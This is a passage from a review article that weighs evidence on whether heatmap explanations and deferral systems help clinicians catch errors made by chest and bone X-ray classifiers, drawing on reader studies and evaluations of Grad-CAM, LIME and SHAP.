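The results were poor even though the maps depended on what the networks had learned. Chapagai and colleagues randomized each network's final layer and compared the Grad-CAM maps from before and after on 200 images. The average correlation was 0.030 for the DenseNet and −0.125 for the transformer, so both passed the randomization test. (Zain and colleagues' DenseNet narrowly failed a test of this type, with a correlation of 0.512, but they used integrated gradients.) A map can depend on training and still be useless for detecting errors, because the training also produced the errors.

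The problem is not limited to Grad-CAM. The team also computed LIME and SHAP maps for the flags on up to 500 images per site. For the DenseNet, the AUROC of enrichment rose from 0.496 at NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi with LIME, and from 0.454 to 0.556 with SHAP, the same shift that Grad-CAM showed. At Stanford, LIME was worse than guessing, at 0.411. For the transformer, both methods stayed between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site.

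Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME often disagreed about which flags had plausible maps. For the DenseNet, the enrichment values from Grad-CAM and SHAP correlated at 0.66 to 0.79, but LIME's correlated with the other two at 0.06 to 0.45. For the transformer, Grad-CAM was the outlier, correlating with the others at 0.08 to 0.22. A hospital that rejected flags with implausible maps would reject flags for different patients depending on which method it used.

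This disagreement might itself be a warning sign, but the study didn't test that. Chapagai and colleagues acknowledge that they examined only one statistic for each map, its concentration on the chest, and that others might behave differently. A measure specific to each finding, such as whether heat for an effusion lies low in the chest, would test plausibility more strictly. They also didn't try heatmap methods designed for transformers.

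The error counts for the NIH data are also unreliable because the labels are noisy, although several radiologists agreed on the labels in both outside collections. The Stanford data had only 10 images with a lesion and 16 with a pneumothorax. The team added the per-finding and refitted analyses after seeing the main results, so these are exploratory. The team also ran no study with readers, so it is not known how radiologists would use the maps at a new hospital.

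### Deciding which cases a radiologist should read

If a hospital can estimate which predictions are likely to be wrong, it can send those cases to a radiologist and let the classifier handle the rest. Chapagai and colleagues mention a 2026 study in which Ademola and Bodhani combined explanation quality with confidence to decide which cases to send. Ademola and Bodhani used a single dataset and reported marginal gains, which fits Chapagai and colleagues' own result.

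Recent work on deferral mostly leaves out heatmaps. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) starts from the rule that the system defers if the radiologist is at least as likely to be right as the classifier. A classifier that is 75% sure should defer to a radiologist who is right 80% of the time early in the morning, but not if fatigue has reduced this to 70% by noon. The paper's system estimates the radiologist's current reliability from recent answers. It outperformed standard deferral methods on CheXpert, although the radiologist in that test was simulated.

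In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used real readings of 324 chest X-rays. Their system chooses among the AI's answer, a radiologist's answer and the answer of a radiologist who has seen the AI's output. Each option alone was right about 92% of the time. The system was right 97.5% of the time and sent 38% of cases to a radiologist.

The large gain isn't evidence that the system can detect individual errors. It reached the same 97.5% when its only input was the name of the finding, so it made the same choice for every patient with a given finding. It had learned who is better at which disease, and adding image features didn't help.

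To work at a new hospital, deferral rules based on confidence need probabilities that are accurate there, but *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) warns that standard confidence scores are often miscalibrated when the images change. The rule it proposes can answer with one label, give a short list of possible labels or defer.

The confidence that a vision-language model states in words is an even worse guide to whether a prediction is wrong. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) found that stated confidence fails as a basis for deferral on brain MRI, and it cites audits in which models' average stated confidence on wrong answers was between 0.82 and 0.97.

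Even a good confidence score only estimates whether a prediction is right, not what the prediction depends on, which is what heatmaps are supposed to show. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, the models that used the image were on average less confident in correct answers that depended on the marked disease than in correct answers that didn't.

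## Do heatmaps help clinicians judge a classifier?

Software that measured how much of a heatmap fell on the chest could hardly distinguish a classifier's correct flags from its wrong ones, but a clinician who knows the anatomy might do better, for example by noticing that a pneumonia heatmap marks the collarbone. Reader studies test this by asking clinicians to diagnose images with different kinds of help from a classifier and comparing the results.

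These studies measure diagnostic accuracy, trust in the classifier and the ability to reject its wrong advice, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a classifier is right on 90 of 100 images and a clinician working alone is right on 80. If seeing the heatmaps leads the clinician to accept every answer, the clinician's accuracy rises to 90% and trust also increases, but the clinician no longer catches any of the classifier's ten errors.

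The displays also differ. A Grad-CAM map is calculated from the network, but two of the best-known experiments used arrows or boxes that radiologists had drawn. Those experiments show how clinicians respond to well-placed marks, but real heatmaps are often poorly placed.

### Heatmaps from a biased model

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023) describe a randomized experiment with real heatmap displays. Clinicians from hospitals in 13 US states each read nine case descriptions and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the patient's breathing to fail. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

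The explanation was a heatmap on the chest X-ray. Some predictions came from models that the team had deliberately biased. One of these gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith report that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. The accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heatmaps didn't help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

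Heatmaps therefore added 1.5 points when the model was good but did not clearly protect clinicians when it was bad. Bone density has little to do with pneumonia, so the bias should have been fairly easy to spot, but a reader still had to notice that the heat followed the bones, realize that bone density reflects age and conclude that the model was using age. The participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and radiologists might have been more critical of the maps.

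### Arrows and boxes drawn by radiologists

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested the effect of adding arrows to chest X-rays. They gave 106 radiologists and 117 internal or emergency medicine physicians eight X-rays with written advice, which was always correct, and each physician saw arrows on half of the cases. A senior radiologist had placed the arrows, although some participants believed the advice came from an AI system and others believed it came from a human colleague.

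The arrows raised accuracy by 5.7% among the nonradiologists. Radiologists improved by 3.4%, which was not statistically significant, but their accuracy was already so high that they had little room to improve. On the hardest case, the arrows seemed to help radiologists too.

Because the advice was always correct, Gaube and colleagues counted a diagnosis as accurate whenever the physician agreed with the advice. The experiment therefore can't show whether the arrows improved physicians' diagnoses or only made the advice more persuasive.

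A later experiment, from 2022, reused the cases. In it, 132 radiologists and 88 other physicians each read eight chest X-rays with help from "ChestAId", a simulated AI tool that gave correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. Part of the experiment compared two types of explanation. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area, and others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's X-ray. Radiologists had prepared both types of explanation.

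| | Box on the X-ray | Typical example beside the X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes led to more correct diagnoses when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, roughly three-quarters of the diagnoses were wrong whichever explanation the physicians saw, and the difference between 23.6% and 26.1% correct could easily be chance. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show whether a box is better or worse than no explanation.

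The study also measured how quickly physicians moved toward or away from the advice. It treated speed as a sign that they trusted the advice without checking it. Physicians followed advice more readily when it came with boxes than with example images, whether or not the advice was right. Yet they didn't rate the boxes as clearly more useful or report more confidence in their diagnoses, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

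### How strongly wrong advice pulls

Clinicians often follow wrong advice even without a heatmap. In *Do as AI say*, an earlier experiment by Gaube's team, radiologists performed 40.1% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and other physicians performed 37.5% better. Their accuracy did not depend on whether they were told the advice came from an AI or a human.

Experience makes radiologists less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but it doesn't fully protect them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with a category suggested by a simulated AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, compared with 79.7% and 19.8% for inexperienced readers. The first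 ten suggestions were all correct, which gave readers a reason to trust the system before it made any mistakes.

A display can affect readers very differently. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* tested three radiologists on chest X-rays with and without an AI's bounding boxes. All three did better with the boxes when the AI had found the abnormality. The table shows their results when the AI had missed one.

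| Reader | AI found the abnormality: without → with boxes | AI missed an abnormality: without → with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 69.8% → 83.3% | 58.3% → 66.7% |
| Radiologist 2 | 82.3% → 99.0% | 66.7% → 16.7% |
| Radiologist 3 | 63.5% → 85.4% | 41.7% → 58.3% |

Radiologist 2 gained a lot from correct boxes but did far worse when the AI missed an abnormality. The percentages for missed abnormalities are consistent with only 12 cases, so they are imprecise, and three readers are too few to show how common this pattern is. But an average over all cases would hide the pattern, especially if the AI misses few abnormalities.

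Most of these experiments varied whether the AI's advice was right but not whether its explanation was good. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compares heatmaps with written explanations of chest X-rays, assessed the two separately. Before the experiment, which used 80 cases, three radiologists judged the AI's finding on 160 examples and rated the correctness of each explanation on a seven-point scale. They generally rated the heatmaps higher than the written explanations. Such ratings let researchers compare a wrong finding that has a convincing heatmap with a right finding that has a poor one.

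### Heatmaps on bone X-rays

The studies closest to shoulder fractures used classifiers trained on MURA. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. Each participant judged whether arm and hand X-rays from an Australian hospital showed an abnormality. They then saw a heatmap and answered again, and finally saw the classifier's yes-or-no answer with its confidence.

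The classifier was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, which left nine errors to catch. It was 99.3% confident in one of those wrong answers.

| Participants and examinations | Accuracy before any feedback | After the heatmap | After the yes-or-no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, classifier right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, classifier wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified radiographers, classifier right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
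| Qualified radiographers, classifier wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

The heatmap helped little even when the classifier was right. Most of the improvement came from the classifier's yes-or-no answer, which also lowered students' accuracy when it was wrong. On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy across both groups fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after they saw the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after they saw the answer. The initial drop was statistically significant.

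The low starting accuracy probably reflects the viewing conditions as well as the readers' skill. About 43% of participants used a mobile phone, and none of them could examine the images as they would at work. Everyone also saw the heatmap before the yes-or-no answer, so the experiment can't show how the heatmap would affect someone who already knew the answer. A group that looked at the X-ray again without a heatmap would have helped separate the effect of the heatmap from that of a second look.

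In an earlier study by the same team, *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024), 12 radiographers who write diagnostic reports judged MURA examinations and compared the heatmaps with the places where they had seen an abnormality. They fully agreed with 22.2% of the maps, partly agreed with 31.9% and disagreed with 45.8%. Yet their consensus diagnosis matched the classifier's answer on 26 of 30 examinations.

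Radiographers said that the AI's feedback would change the diagnosis in only two of 216 responses, and that it might in 35. These experts didn't seem easy to sway, although they were predicting their own behavior. The team had excluded images with surgical hardware, so the study doesn't show how radiographers would react to a map that marked a plate instead of a fracture.

Both papers call the maps Grad-CAM but cite a technique other than Grad-CAM for producing them. The papers are evidence about how radiographers respond to heatmaps, but it is uncertain whether that evidence applies to Grad-CAM.

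### Trust follows agreement

In the 2024 study, the radiographers' trust correlated more strongly with their agreement with the heatmap (a rank correlation of about 0.5) than with their agreement with the yes-or-no answer (about 0.3). Though reasonable, this reaction limits the map's value as a check. The map will increase a reader's trust when the reader and the classifier make the same mistake for the same apparent reason, and a coarse map may reduce trust in a correct answer.

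Lower trust can be a good result. In the 2025 study, average trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. The drop was sensible because the classifier was wrong on nine of 21 examinations. A useful explanation should increase the difference in trust between right and wrong answers, which average trust doesn't measure.

Much of the literature nevertheless treats higher trust as success. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. Such results, like the experts' answers to unblinded questions in the shoulder study, mostly show that clinicians approve of explanations.

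*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Methods that mark image regions often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI, but their effect on decisions and overreliance was less clear. Explanations based on similar examples or medical concepts had somewhat better support. The review calls the evidence methodologically fragile.

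Some reader studies report large benefits. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But they had already seen the images once, which could explain part of both gains. The Grad-CAM maps also matched the tumors unusually well, peaking inside the marked area 91% of the time, so the result may not apply to chest X-rays, where maps are commonly much less precise.

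### The "false hope" argument

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that the reader of a heatmap must still decide whether the network used the marked region for the right reason. If a map for pneumonia highlights an area beside the heart, the network may have responded to hazy lung, to the heart's border or to a texture produced by the scanner. The map could look the same in all three cases. Readers tend to assume that the network used the feature they would have used.

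The first part of this argument applies even to a perfectly faithful map, as in the example of the two implants that differ in one fin.

The evidence for the second part, a claim about people, is less direct. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study, one radiologist said that a heatmap boosts confidence "because I can see what it saw." Ghassemi and colleagues warn about this assumption. But it can't fully explain Jabbour and colleagues' results, because their explanations highlighted features that clinicians should have recognized as irrelevant. Those clinicians may have ignored the heatmaps or not understood them.

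Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that explanations offer little reassurance about an individual patient. They recommend thoroughly testing a model, both at the hospital where it was developed and elsewhere, as a more direct way to establish that it is safe.

Defenders of heatmaps can reply that auditing a model is a different task from diagnosing one patient, and Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can help with auditing. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* makes this case for networks that predict from photographs of the face and neck whether inserting a breathing tube will be difficult. If Grad-CAM highlights background texture or compression artifacts, developers can discover a fault that would not show up in the AUROC.

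Unlike a clinician, an auditor can inspect hundreds of maps, edit the images and run the network again, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped side markers. An auditor can therefore follow up a suspicious map with a test. But the anesthesiology review also treats heat on the jaw and neck as validation of the model. That inference is much weaker, because the network could be using an irrelevant feature of the jaw.

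Heatmaps could also be used in teaching. An instructor who knows the diagnosis can choose cases where the map is right and use it to direct a student's attention to a subtle fracture. The instructor can also show misleading maps, so that students learn not to accept them automatically. Nonradiologists improved when shown arrows, which suggests that visual guidance can help less experienced readers. However, students in the 2025 bone study did worse after seeing heatmaps, and none of these experiments tested whether participants later read X-rays better without the display.

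A different kind of explanation might close the gap. A counterfactual explanation shows how the image would have to change for the classifier to change its answer, which can reveal which feature within a region matters. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes an evaluation in which 12 radiology residents understood a classifier's decisions significantly better with counterfactual images than with heatmaps. However, clinicians may understand a decision better and still not notice that it is wrong.

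The FUTURE-AI guideline, an international consensus on trustworthy AI in health care published in the *BMJ* in 2025, still includes explainability among its six principles, but it doesn't treat a heatmap as sufficient. It recommends that developers find out from users what explanations they need, then evaluate whether the explanations are correct and how they affect users. This is compatible with much of the "false hope" argument, since a heatmap that looks good but doesn't improve decisions would fail the evaluation of its effect on users.

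### One map for a fracture and one against

Showing only the evidence for the classifier's answer may encourage clinicians to accept it. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) studied a system that instead gives one explanation for each possible outcome. The clinician weighs the explanations somewhat as a judge hears both sides, which is why the researchers call a later version of the idea "Judicial AI".

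Pe, Famiglini and colleagues (2024), in *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*, applied this to spinal fractures. They used 630 cropped X-ray images from 151 patients to train a network with one output for "fracture" and one for "absence of fracture". For each image, they used HiResCAM to make a heatmap from each output, and the two maps didn't overlap.

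The second map can show evidence against a fracture, which an ordinary heatmap leaves out. But as with the maps of normal shoulders, heat on one smooth edge of bone can't show that the network checked the rest.

Pe and colleagues tried two other designs. In one, they used separate networks for the two maps, tuning the first to miss few fractures and the second to raise few false alarms. In the other, they trained additional networks to imitate the original pairs of maps. Four radiologists, two of them still in training, then marked the fractures on 27 images. The team compared the combined markings with the broader of two map types.

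| Design | IoU of the "fracture" map | IoU of the "absence of fracture" map |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 7.3% | 2.1% |
| Two classifiers | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Networks that imitate the maps | 8.3% | 2.4% |

The "fracture" maps overlapped the marked areas more than the opposing maps did, as they should, but the overlap was low for every design. The radiologists' markings were also a poor reference, because they agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict (kappa 0.025). The imitation maps' slightly higher overlap doesn't make them better explanations, because they come from networks trained to reproduce heatmaps and are a step further from the classifier's own calculation.

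In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) tested whether the pairs improved diagnosis, which this evaluation did not, using activation maps on spine X-rays. Experienced users became more accurate on complex cases (*p* = 0.045), and the reported overall increase in accuracy was 0.24. Confidence also rose, especially on complex cases. Less experienced users benefited less, possibly because they found comparing two maps too demanding.

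The result is promising but needs replication, since a *p* value just below 0.05 for one group on one type of case is weak evidence. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the method may reduce overreliance on AI. Researchers could test that directly by giving some readers a single recommendation with its heatmap and others the pair of maps, then comparing how often each group makes the same mistakes as the classifier.
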